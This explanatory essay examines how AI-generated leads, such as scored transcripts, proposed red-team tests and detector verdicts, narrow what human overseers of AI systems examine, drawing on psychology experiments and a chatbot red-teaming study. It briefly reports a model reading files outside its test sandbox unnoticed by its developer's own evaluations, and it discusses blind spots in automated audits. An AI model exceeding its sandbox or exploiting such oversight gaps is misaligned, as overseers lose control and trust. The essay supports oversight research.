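# How AI-suggested leads narrow what human overseers think to examine

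## What a lead is and how narrowing can be measured

People who oversee AI systems look for problems mostly by running tests and reading records of what the systems did. Increasingly, another AI system suggests where to look. Suppose an overseer at an AI company has 5,000 transcripts from a week of testing, each a full record of a model's messages and actions on one task, and has time to read thirty. A second AI system has scored all 5,000 for how worrying they seem and put the top thirty in a folder. The overseer reads those thirty, finds problems in eleven and writes them up, and nobody opens the other 4,970.

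The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes evaluations that generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. At two dozen pages each, thirty transcripts come to 720 pages. For its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts reviewed hundreds by hand. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that reading everything is impractical with large datasets. They suggest sampling transcripts at random or by some strategy, such as choosing runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, and using automated "scanners" to find cases for a person to review. Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, works much like the folder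 of thirty, in that one AI holds test conversations with a model, another scores them, and the most concerning go to a human reader.

A lead is a suggestion of where to look or what to suspect. Examples include each transcript in the folder, a proposed test, a flagged passage, a ranked candidate or a hypothesis about why something failed. An overseer is anyone responsible for finding what is wrong with a system, a case or a piece of work, so the term covers radiologists, detectives and code reviewers as well as people who test AI. Unflagged material is everything the AI did not point to.

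*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) takes AI auditing to mean systematically probing a system with diverse inputs to uncover its failures. Red-teaming is auditing in which the tester plays an attacker and tries to make the system misbehave. An investigator agent is an AI system that examines another AI system or its records and reports what it finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran such agents on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent inspected a model's internal workings, hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. A report of that finding would give its reader a good lead about bottled water but no lead about anything else the model might be doing.

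### Search and judgement

Leads can affect an overseer's search, meaning what they examine, and their judgement, meaning what they conclude about it. The auditing system that Park and colleagues built has a separate agent for each. Its Scenario Generator can affect search by proposing messages to send to a shopping chatbot. Its Detector reads the finished conversation and can affect judgement by naming a type of failure and giving it a risk level, which the tester then confirms or dismisses.

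An output can sometimes be both a lead and a verdict. Petri's scores determine which transcripts reach a person, who then knows before reading them that they were judged bad. Highlighting a sentence in a long conversation passes judgment on that sentence and also draws attention away from the sentences around it.

Search deserves most of the attention here because its failures are harder to notice than wrong judgements. A second reader can open the same transcript and disagree with a judgement, but if nobody opens the transcript, there is no judgement to dispute. While an outside partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1, the model read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the test ran. Anthropic acknowledges that the partner caught this and its own evaluations did not. The partner then searched further and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing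 on the same evaluation. The first finding served as a useful lead, because knowing what to look for led the partner to a case already in the records.

Three established terms describe ways in which a lead can pull an overseer off course, and each touches the two stages differently.

Anchoring occurs when the first value or idea a person sees pulls their later estimates and ideas towards it. The classic experiments tested judgement by showing people an arbitrary number and then asking them to estimate another. Examples can also anchor search. In the study by Park and colleagues, one tester used a few AI-written tests and then began writing new ones in a similar style.

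Tunnel vision means settling on one suspect or explanation early, then letting it guide both the search for evidence and the judgement of what that evidence means. Search and judgement reinforce each other. For example, an investigator who reads an ambiguous finding as confirmation has less reason to look elsewhere.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Accepting a false alarm is an error of judgement, while missing an unreported problem is usually a failure of search. The second form is the one that matters for the 4,970 unopened transcripts.

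Narrowing happens when the leads given reduce the range of places or hypotheses an overseer examines. It does not require anyone to be biased. An overseer can read the thirty transcripts with complete scepticism and overrule half the scores, yet never look at any other transcripts.

### Four measures

Individual breadth is how many different places or hypotheses one overseer examines. Collective breadth is how many a group of overseers examines between them, counting each place or hypothesis only once, even if several people examine it. One can rise while the other falls.

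Suppose ten testers each have an hour to look for faults in a chatbot, which might show twelve kinds of failure. Working alone, each tester has time to think up tests for three kinds. Two or three testers cover each kind, and no two testers share more than one kind. Then all ten get the same AI tool. Because they no longer have to invent tests, each covers five kinds in the hour, but the tool suggests tests for only the same six kinds, and the testers follow it. Each tester skips one of the six, and no more than two skip the same one.

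To count problems as well, suppose the chatbot really has one failure of each kind, and a tester who examines a kind has an even chance of noticing the failure. On average the two groups then come out like this:

| | No leads | Same leads for all |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds examined per tester (individual breadth) | 3 | 5 |
| Kinds examined by the group (collective breadth) | 12 | 6 |
| Average overlap between two testers | 11% | 70% |
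| Reports of a failure | 15 | 25 |
| Different failures found | about 10 | 6 |
| Miss rate on the six kinds the tool never proposes | 13–25% | 100% |

Every tester in the second group could truthfully say that the tool broadened their own search, even though the group as a whole looked at half as much.

The example favors the unaided testers by assuming that they choose widely different kinds. If all ten had chosen the same three obvious kinds, their collective breadth would have been three, and the tool would have doubled it. The tool would also not reduce collective breadth if it gave each tester a different set of five kinds drawn from all twelve. So the effect of leads on a group depends on how varied people's choices are without them, and on whether everyone gets the same leads.

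The third row of the table measures that variety. The overlap between two overseers is the number of items both covered, divided by the number that at least one of them covered. If two testers each cover three kinds and have one in common, their overlap is one in five, or 20%. The average overlap across all pairs is called "any-2 agreement". Hertzum and Jacobsen introduced it in 2003 to compare the problems that different evaluators find in a piece of software, according to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*.

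People working unaided overlap little in what they find. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions of people trying out a product. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. Only 20% of these were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. Since everyone watched the same tapes, the differences came from what each person noticed and counted as a problem. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found the same pattern among novices and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65% across methods. The invented 11% is inside that range and the 70% is above it, though the comparison is loose because the usability figures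 are for problems found and the table's are for kinds examined.

Low overlap may mean that evaluators are careless or cannot agree on what a problem is, which is how it looks to someone who wants a reliable method. It also means that a second and third evaluator are worth adding. Because 46% of the problems appeared on only one evaluator's list, the group could have missed many of them if any one evaluator had been dropped. Leads that increase overlap make a group more consistent but may also make most of its members redundant.

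The fourth measure is the miss rate on unflagged material, which is the share of problems in that material that the overseers fail to find. It measures the harm from leads most directly, but it is the hardest to obtain because nobody knows how many problems the unflagged material contains. Researchers can plant known faults there, have people read a random sample of it, or estimate the total from how much independent reviewers' findings overlap (the capture-recapture method). Even informal reading helps. Dubois and colleagues describe a set of 1,247 transcripts of hacking exercises in which models sometimes refused to continue. They searched for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry" and got a few hits. Reading by hand showed that some plain refusals contained none of the obvious keywords, so counting only the hits would have given too low a total.

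A small random sample can't rule out a large number of problems. If the overseer in the opening example read thirty of the unflagged transcripts at random and found nothing wrong, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with problems in nearly 10% of the unflagged transcripts, or more than 450 of them.

All of these measures also depend on how someone has divided the space into categories. Park and colleagues sorted every test by attack strategy, and their Scenario Generator drew its proposals from the same list of strategies, so the AI's tests always fitted a category. A tester's own test that fitted none went under "Other", where two quite different ideas would count as one. Most of the "Other" tests were too vague to be attacks at all, so this probably had only a slight effect on the study's measure. But a breadth score built on the tool's own categories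 cannot show that everyone has missed a category the tool lacks.

### Compared with what?

Leads should be compared with the search people would have done without them, because any real search looks bad next to a perfect one. The folder of thirty leaves out 4,970 transcripts, but so would any other thirty. If ten of the 5,000 contain a serious fault, an overseer who picks thirty at random has about a 6% chance of opening at least one of them. A scoring system with many blind spots could easily do better. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its own automated audit, which runs mostly in English and has limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working together. Anthropic also says that full coverage is impossible. These gaps don't show that the audit narrowed anyone's search, because people working without it would also have had blind spots.

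Narrowing should be measured by comparing what a person examines with leads to what the same person examines in the same time without them. Park and colleagues came close to this by having 71 students audit the chatbot for twelve minutes with AI help and twelve minutes without. Thirty-five worked unaided first and 36 had the help first, so that practice would not favour either condition. As in any design of this kind, those who had help first may have carried some of the AI's ideas into their unaided session, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

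Outside an experiment, there is usually no second investigation, run without the AI, to compare with the first. An independent first pass, in which overseers conduct and record their own search before seeing any lead, provides part of that comparison because it shows what they thought to examine unprompted. It does not show what they would have examined next with the time they instead spent following leads.

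Even with the right comparison, a count of problems is not enough to measure narrowing, because it can rise for several reasons. If overseers with leads find more problems, the leads have worked in one sense, but the overseers may still have examined less. In the table, reports rise from 15 to 25 while the number of different failures falls from about ten to six, because the testers keep finding the same ones. Removing duplicates would fix that error, but even a count of different failures can hide narrowing. If the tool's six kinds had held ten failures each and the rest one each, the group with leads would on average have found more different failures than the group without (about 60, against somewhere between 50 and 57), while looking at only half the kinds. Whether that is a good trade depends on what was in the other half. Leads can also raise a count by changing only the overseer's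 judgement, as when an overseer reports something because it is labelled "high risk" but would otherwise have considered it harmless.

Conversely, a total can fall a little while its contents change a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent access to the 50 highest-scoring transcripts from a set of Petri runs. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of its investigations, against 35.5% without the transcripts, but it did well on a different set of behaviours. Someone comparing only the totals would have dropped the transcripts, even though they made the agent much better at finding some behaviours.

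## Experiments on anchors, lists and first ideas

Psychologists studied how suggestions affect thinking long before there were AI leads to test. They typically gave one group a number, a partial list or a problem with an obvious first answer, changed or removed it for another group, and compared what the two groups came up with. The results show several ways a suggestion can limit thinking, some of which have little to do with where people search. They can't show how far people trust an AI, because none of the suggestions came from one.

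### Starting numbers

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

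People can also work out the starting number for themselves. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the first number they have, move in the right direction and stop too soon.

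Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated thirteen well-known experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They took four anchoring questions from a study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, including one about the height of Mount Everest, and found a larger effect on all four than the original study had. Anchoring also affects professionals. Joyce and Biddle (1981) gave practising auditors different irrelevant figures for how common management fraud was, and the figures had a marked effect on the auditors' own estimates.

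The failures concern numbers that people merely happen to see. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that a number in the surroundings, such as the one in a restaurant's name, could shift people's estimates even when nobody asked them to compare the two. Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce this kind of effect in 2020 and found little sign of it. A number seems to shift people's estimates much only if they first consider it as a possible answer.

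How much anchoring carries over to leads depends on why it happens. If the cause is insufficient adjustment, anchoring applies only to numbers, because adjustment needs a scale. No scale connects the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often to the hypothesis that it hides its mistakes. Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that asking whether the answer might be 65 makes people think of reasons why it could be near 65, and that those reasons then shape the estimate. The advice to "consider the opposite" rests on the same reasoning. Something similar could happen with a hypothesis, but the direct effect would be on judgement, by making that hypothesis seem more likely.

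The wheel-of-fortune experiment is good evidence that an AI's risk score will pull an overseer's own score towards it. People often cite it as evidence that a list of AI leads will stop anyone from thinking of something else, but it is weak evidence for that. The tester in the study by Park and colleagues began writing tests in the AI's style, which did not involve adjusting a number, so experiments on lists and first ideas are a better guide to that behaviour.

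### A list with branches missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran the experiment that comes closest to giving people a list of leads. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of how people judge risks, also describes it. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its main causes and each of those into more specific ones. Engineers draw such trees for nuclear plants and waste stores, but this one showed why a car might fail to start.

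The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labelled "All Other Problems". One group of college students saw all seven. A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both pruned trees kept "All Other Problems", and every group read that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch in their tree.

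Removing a branch from the diagram does not change what goes wrong with cars, so students who saw a pruned tree should have moved the missing branches' share into "other". Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "other" and a total of 39% to starting, ignition and mischief. With those three branches missing, "other" should have been 46.8%, but it was 14%. Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

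| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Share of the missing probability that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

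Most of the missing probability went to the branches still shown. Among the students in the first row, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. A second study produced the same pattern, and people given a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start at all. If that carries over to AI oversight, a short list of suspected faults could make the listed faults look more important and the AI system look safer.

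Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics seem to have done a little better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same branches missing moved 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part across both versions of the tree, and even they gave "other" less than half the probability it should have had.

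The student groups that saw the pruned trees were also small, with 29 and 26 people, compared with 93 who saw the full tree. "Should have been" means consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and those estimates may have been wrong about cars.

The authors' explanation is that people did not think of the missing causes, so they could not allow for them. If they are right, the result matters a great deal for search, because an overseer cannot examine a possibility that doesn't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate this explanation, called availability, from two others, ambiguity and credibility. People may file an omitted cause under a branch they can see (ambiguity), for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important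 (credibility). Credibility could be a particular problem with AI leads. An overseer who knows that a tool scanned all 5,000 transcripts may reasonably take the absence of a flag as evidence that a transcript is fine, even if the tool could not detect certain faults.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain the fault-tree result differently. They propose that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, which is 14% each with seven branches and 25% each with four, and then adjust too little. The result would then be another case of anchoring, with the layout of the list setting the anchor. It would also be much less relevant to search, because it would show how people divide up 100 points rather than what they can think of. They found this kind of bias in five studies. It was smaller when people knew more about the subject,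 but leading experts in decision analysis still had it.

A pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the car results. A student who believed that 47% of failures lay outside the three named branches, and who was pulled towards 25%, would have answered somewhere between the two, but the average answer was 14%. All three groups in the table gave "other" less than 25%, when they should have given it well over that. Something else also lowered their estimates, plausibly that they forgot the missing branches.

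Even so, the participants only gave estimates and were not asked to list causes or inspect a car. Applying their estimates to a search requires assuming that people look where they think the problems are. If the students had divided a ten-hour search in proportion to their answers, those with the first pruned tree would have spent 1.4 hours outside its three named branches. Based on the full-tree group's estimates, they should have spent 4.7 hours there.

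The same results show that a complete list can widen a search by reminding people of causes they would otherwise neglect. Students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave them a combined 39%, while most of those who didn't see them hardly allowed for them. The experiment can't settle whether a partial list is worse than no list, because every group had a tree of some kind, and people with no list might forget the ignition system too.

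### Recall with part of the list in view

Memory research does include that missing comparison, between people given cues and people given none. In the founding experiments, which Slamecka ran in 1968, participants studied a list of words. One group then saw a random selection of those words as cues and tried to recall the rest, while a control group tried to recall the whole list without cues. According to Lehmer's dissertation, Slamecka expected the cues to help, because he thought the words were linked in memory and seeing some would bring back others. Instead, people with cues recalled fewer of the remaining words than people without them.

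This effect is called part-list cueing. In *Deceitful hints*, Pepe, Moyer and colleagues (2023) combined 109 samples with 5,605 participants and found a robust, medium-sized impairment in recall. By the usual convention, medium means about half a standard deviation, so roughly 69% of people without cues would recall more of the remaining words than the average person with them. Neither the number of cues nor the time allowed for recall made a significant difference, so a shorter list or a longer session might not remove the effect.

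Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One account is blocking, in which people keep thinking of the cue words they have just read, and this makes the other words harder to recall. Another is that the cues disrupt the order in which a person would have recalled the list. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews the evidence for an interplay of harmful and helpful mechanisms. Cues can help when they bring back the setting in which people learned the material, which matters more when their memory of that setting has faded. This fits Pepe and colleagues' finding that the impairment is weaker when more time has passed between study and test.

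Unlike insufficient adjustment, blocked recall should apply directly to a list of leads, at least when overseers are drawing on what they already know. Suppose an experienced tester knows thirty ways in which chatbots fail and, working alone, would think of twelve in an hour (all numbers here are invented). An AI tool then lists ten of the thirty. Without the list, the tester would probably have thought of eight of the other twenty, but with it on screen the tester thinks of only six. The tester now has sixteen kinds of failure to test instead of twelve, but the number the tester contributed has fallen from twelve to six. If everyone on a team gets the same ten leads, their searches will differ only in the failures they think of themselves.

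The comparison is limited because overseers mostly learned what they know months or years ago, and the effect weakens with delay. The comparison also doesn't cover failures that nobody has seen before, because there is nothing to recall.

Timing seems to matter a lot. In two experiments, students could choose when to see the cues. They tended to wait until they had recalled nearly everything they were going to, and the cues then did no harm. Overseers who finish an independent first pass before opening the leads would be in much the same position.

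The choice of cues also matters. Most of these experiments used random cues, but in one with 195 young Americans, researchers chose them using a model of memory search. People recalled significantly more with the cue that the model rated best than with the one it rated worst. Good cues pointed to a part of memory the person had not yet searched. This comparison doesn't show that the best cue is better than no cue, but it does suggest that a tool that proposes leads an overseer hasn't yet considered could work better than one that gives everyone the same top ten leads.

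### A first idea that works

A single idea can limit a search even when the idea is correct. The evidence comes from chess, where researchers can set a problem with two solutions and know which is better. Players in these experiments were asked to find the quickest checkmate. The familiar solution was the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It took five moves, while a less familiar solution took three.

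Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2014) reports that players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to notice the faster solution. When the researchers moved one bishop, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the board almost unchanged, the players found the faster mate. They had been able to see it before, but the familiar solution had kept them from noticing it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

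Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked expert chess players' eyes to find out how a first idea keeps people from finding a better one. After finding the familiar solution, the players reported that they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. The first idea directs a person's attention to features that bring the same idea back.

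Skill protects people to some degree. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, the same three researchers measured the effect in players of different skill levels. The familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, but the strongest players were the least affected.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed from eye movements that players' attention stayed on a familiar first idea when it worked. When the familiar move was a blunder, however, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually stopped looking at that part of the board.

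If leads behave like this, correct leads are the most likely to narrow a search. An overseer who finds a real fault may keep reading for further signs of it and miss a worse one in the same transcript, whereas an overseer whose lead comes to nothing has a reason to look elsewhere. Most developers are trying to make leads more accurate, which would not fix this problem and might make it worse. False leads can still do damage. A strong player can refute a bad move within seconds, but a wrong hypothesis about an AI model may take days to rule out, and the overseer's attention stays on it in the meantime.

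The chess result is also a reason not to rely on what overseers say about their own search. The players were sincere when they said they were looking for something better, so a survey asking testers whether they had kept an open mind would have missed the effect. This is a reason to record what people examined.

Unlike overseers given AI leads, these players thought of the first idea themselves. An idea from outside may be easier to drop, or harder if it comes from a trusted tool. A rule-discovery task with a chatbot comes closer to testing this.

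### Auditors with a questionnaire

Financial auditors are overseers, and their profession has used lists of leads for decades. A red-flag questionnaire asks about signs that often accompany fraud, such as weak controls or executives living beyond their means. Pincus (1989) tested one with 137 auditors who had run audits. Some read the accounts of a company where fraud had taken place, and the others read those of a company where it had not. In each group, some had the questionnaire and some did not. The questionnaire did not improve auditors' judgements of fraud risk in either case, and it made them worse in one.

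Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested lists at both the judgement and search stages. They gave 69 auditors the details of a real fraud case that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors with a standard risk checklist mistakenly rated the risk lower than those without one.

In the other half of the experiment, the auditors planned which procedures to carry out after rating the risk. Some received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of checks, while the others designed a plan from scratch. Asare and Wright compared each plan with one approved by a panel of experts. The auditors with the standard programme planned a less effective search for the fraud and were no more willing to ask a fraud specialist for help. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not produce better plans either,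 so suspecting a problem did not help them decide where to look for it.

Forgetting what the list omits could explain both results, but so could the quality of the list. When Albrecht and Romney asked audit partners about 87 red flags in 1986, only about a third were useful for predicting fraud. Hackenbrack (1992) gave 74 auditors a mixture of relevant and irrelevant facts about a company, and the irrelevant facts weakened the effect of the relevant ones on their ratings. An auditor who answers dozens of questions and finds nothing wrong in most of them may feel reassured even if one answer is alarming, which would lower the rating even if the list hadn't narrowed what the auditor thought to examine.

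Fraud also poses its own problem because somebody is trying to hide it. The people under audit can usually get hold of a standard list and make sure that everything on it looks normal. Asare and Wright conclude that auditors facing a high risk of fraud need to reason more strategically.

Other experiments with auditors suggest that a better list, or a different way of using it, can help. Rose and colleagues (2009) found that fraud specialists group red flags differently from the official auditing standard, for example by treating management's pressure on the auditors as a separate category. Auditors given a checklist grouped the same way as the specialists' gave similar risk ratings to them. In an experiment on brainstorming, groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on the list less. Discussion may have given them another source of ideas, which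 an auditor working alone with a questionnaire doesn't have.

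## Testers who audit a chatbot with AI-proposed tests

People wrote all the lists and hints in those experiments. Park and colleagues instead studied leads from an AI, in the most direct test so far of whether such leads narrow a search.

The 71 students were all taking one course at a US university, and most had never red-teamed anything. In class in February 2026, they had to find as many failures as they could in the shopping chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Each student picked a product and one or more of eight failure types, such as unsafe recommendations, bias, invented facts or mishandled personal data. They then sent the chatbot a message meant to trigger the chosen failures, read the reply and filed a report.

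The students did all of this themselves in the unaided session and had help from three AI agents in the other. The Scenario Generator offered three messages at a time, each with a sentence explaining its purpose. Students could send one unchanged, edit it, ask for more or ignore all three. The Detector assessed the finished conversation, and the Report Generator then drafted the report for the student to check.

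Students in both sessions had leads, because the researchers began each class by going through the eight failure types and demonstrating one or two attacks. The experiment therefore compares AI leads plus a human briefing with the briefing alone. Briefings can matter a lot. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They also gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions, keeping everything else fixed. The attacker had more successful attacks when the instructions included examples and fewer when they defined the harm. People may not respond to instructions as an AI does. But the students would probably have thought of fewer failure types without a briefing, and the experiment can't show how AI leads compare with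 an unprompted search.

### More strategies, nearly the same failure types

With AI help, the average tester's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. A success is a message that made the chatbot fail, according to the tester who sent it. Testers also covered more ground:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by all testers | 248 | 310 |
| Successful messages | 11 | 51 |
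| Average success rate per tester | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per tester | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per tester | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types aimed at per tester | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Median number of testers using each strategy | 10 | 21.5 |

A strategy here is the way a message pressures the chatbot, for example by claiming professional standing or building a question on a false assumption. The increases in strategies and products remained significant after Park and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The increase in failure types narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance even before the correction. Thirty testers had more success with help, six had less, and the other 35 had none in either session.

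Testers covered more strategies with the leads largely because they worked faster. They sent an average of 3.5 messages without help and 4.4 with it, so the 0.8 extra strategies came with 0.9 extra messages. The number of strategies per message hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.76. The leads probably did a little more than speed people up, since a fourth or fifth message is more likely than a second to repeat a strategy. Covering more strategies in the same twelve minutes is still a gain in individual breadth.

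The design of the Scenario Generator probably explains why strategies rose so much more than failure types. Its instructions required a different strategy for each of the three messages it offered, so a tester who sent two of them would normally have tried two strategies. But it took the failure types from the tester, so someone thinking only about unsafe products got three new ways of asking about them. An optional helper could suggest the two or three failure types most likely to expose a fault with that product, which would tend to send people with similar products to similar faults.

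AI-proposed tests are useful to a tester who has already decided what to worry about, but less useful to an overseer whose main risk is overlooking a whole type of failure. The average tester left more than five of the eight types untouched in both sessions.

### What happened to the group

As a group, the testers used every strategy and found every failure type in both sessions, so their collective breadth didn't change by that measure. But with 71 testers and only a dozen strategy labels, somebody would almost certainly have tried each strategy even if the group had strongly favoured a few.

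The number of people who used each strategy is more informative. Without help, four of the strategies had three or fewer users, and only two people tried claiming a credential or asking for private data. With help, every strategy had at least four users. Strategies averaged about 15 users without help, but the median was only 10, so a few popular strategies accounted for most of the use. With help, the average was about 20 and the median 21.5, so people were spread more evenly.

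Most companies would have a much smaller team. If a company picked five of these students at random, the chance that at least one of them would try a strategy used by 10 of the 71 is about 54%. For a strategy used by 21 or 22, it is about 85%. For a strategy that only two people tried unaided, the chance would rise from 14% to at least 26% with the AI. A small team would therefore probably have covered more strategies with the AI than without it. The opposite happened in the invented example, where ten testers all got the same six leads. The results differ because the Scenario Generator varied its strategies and built its messages around each tester's choices.

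However, these figures are counts of labels, and Park and colleagues did not measure how similar the messages were within a label. They could be quite similar, because the Scenario Generator worked from one example of each relevant strategy. Two students who chose the same failure type and a similar product may have received nearly the same message, whereas messages they wrote themselves might have differed more. The group could therefore have covered every category while trying fewer distinct messages in each.

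Researchers can check for this narrowing by comparing the wording of the tests. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) did so for attacks that an AI wrote and sent without human help. Their system rewrote test messages from the point of view of an invented person, or persona. When every message used the persona of a historical revisionist, the success rate rose from 15.3% to 25.7%, but the messages shared slightly more of their words than before. A political strategist persona also raised success, but reduced variety more. When the system invented a new expert persona to suit each message, success rose to 22.3% and variety rose too. So a single good source of leads can find more failures while making the tests more alike, and changing the source can avoid much of that loss of variety. Shared words are a crude measure, though, because two messages can use different words to try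 the same thing.

### How testers used the suggestions

Testers differed in how much they relied on the Scenario Generator. In the assisted session, nearly half (33 of 71) sent only AI-written messages, although they still chose the targets and picked from the AI's suggestions. Another 17 mixed AI-written messages with their own, and 21 used none from the AI.

In the survey afterwards, 24 testers said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of themselves. Ten thought their own messages were more creative or effective than the suggested ones. One tester found the suggestions a good starting point when short of ideas, but not much use with a clear idea already in mind. That fits the memory experiments, in which cues did little harm once people had recalled nearly everything they could.

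Six of the 71 testers described anchoring. One wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". Six is probably an undercount, because only 38 testers wrote any messages of their own in the assisted session, and the others had little chance to notice a change in how they wrote. The survey questions were also open-ended, and none was directly about anchoring. Some testers may have been anchored without knowing it, like the chess players who kept looking at their first solution.

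The results for messages that testers wrote themselves are harder to interpret. These messages succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unaided session. AI-written messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 12.9%. Testers may have learned from the suggestions and applied what they learned to their own ideas, and one said that writing messages became easier after getting the hang of it. If so, copying the AI's style may have improved results even where it made the tests more alike.

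But in the assisted session, the Detector and the Report Generator also worked on messages that the testers had written themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from people judging the same kind of reply more harshly.

### 275 flags and 51 successes

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests (89%). Testers recorded the same failure category as the Detector in 264 of those 275 tests and the same severity in 222. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. Only 51 of the 310 tests counted as successes, far fewer than there should have been if testers accepted nearly everything the Detector reported. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence of automation bias.

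Part of the answer is how Park and colleagues scored success. They had another AI model, GPT-5.2, read the tester's notes and final report and extract what the tester had concluded. They did not use the Detector's flags, or the category and severity that the tester recorded. They told GPT-5.2 not to make its own judgment of the chatbot's reply, and to count a success if the tester's notes were ambiguous or described a real problem.

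At least 224 of the 275 flagged tests did not count as successes, including at least 213 in which the tester had recorded the Detector's category. Testers rated 133 of the assisted tests "High" or "Critical", but at least 82 of these were not successes. Even without the Detector, testers in the unaided session gave 35 tests one of these two ratings but had only 11 successes.

I think many students used the labels to record what a test was meant to expose and how bad that would be, whether or not the chatbot failed.

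If so, the 96% agreement is partly due to most tests having an obvious aim, and it is weak evidence that people accepted the Detector's verdicts.

The drafted reports make the discrepancy harder to explain. The Report Generator worked from the Detector's verdict, so if the Detector had judged that the chatbot failed nine tests out of ten, most of the drafts should have described a failure. Testers sent in almost all of them unchanged, which should have produced well over 51 successes. The 275 flags may include cases in which the Detector named a category of risk but passed the reply, though the published figures don't show whether they do.

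Testers' comments suggest that the AI both helped and hurt their judgement. Some said the Detector caught safety problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless replies. One admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping. An unedited draft could still be accurate, but nobody can tell how many of the 150 were without an independent check.

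This uncertainty also affects the main result, because success depended on the tester's written conclusion, and an AI had usually drafted the report in the assisted session. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore reflect both better tests and a greater readiness to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from. They also did not count distinct failures, so some of the 51 successes may be the same fault found again.

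The experiment can't isolate the effect of the proposed tests because all three agents were present in the assisted session. A version with the Scenario Generator alone would come much closer to measuring how leads affect testers' search. The testers were also novices, who have few strategies of their own for suggestions to displace, so they probably gain more from suggestions and lose less than a professional red-teamer would.

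The short sessions also favoured the AI, because a ready-made message saves testers the time it takes to get started. In a study of people testing an image generator, participants took more than twelve minutes on average to submit their first report, which is as long as each of Park and colleagues' sessions. Testing a chatbot may be faster, but unaided testers would have more chance to catch up if they had an hour or a day.

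### Tools designed to avoid priming

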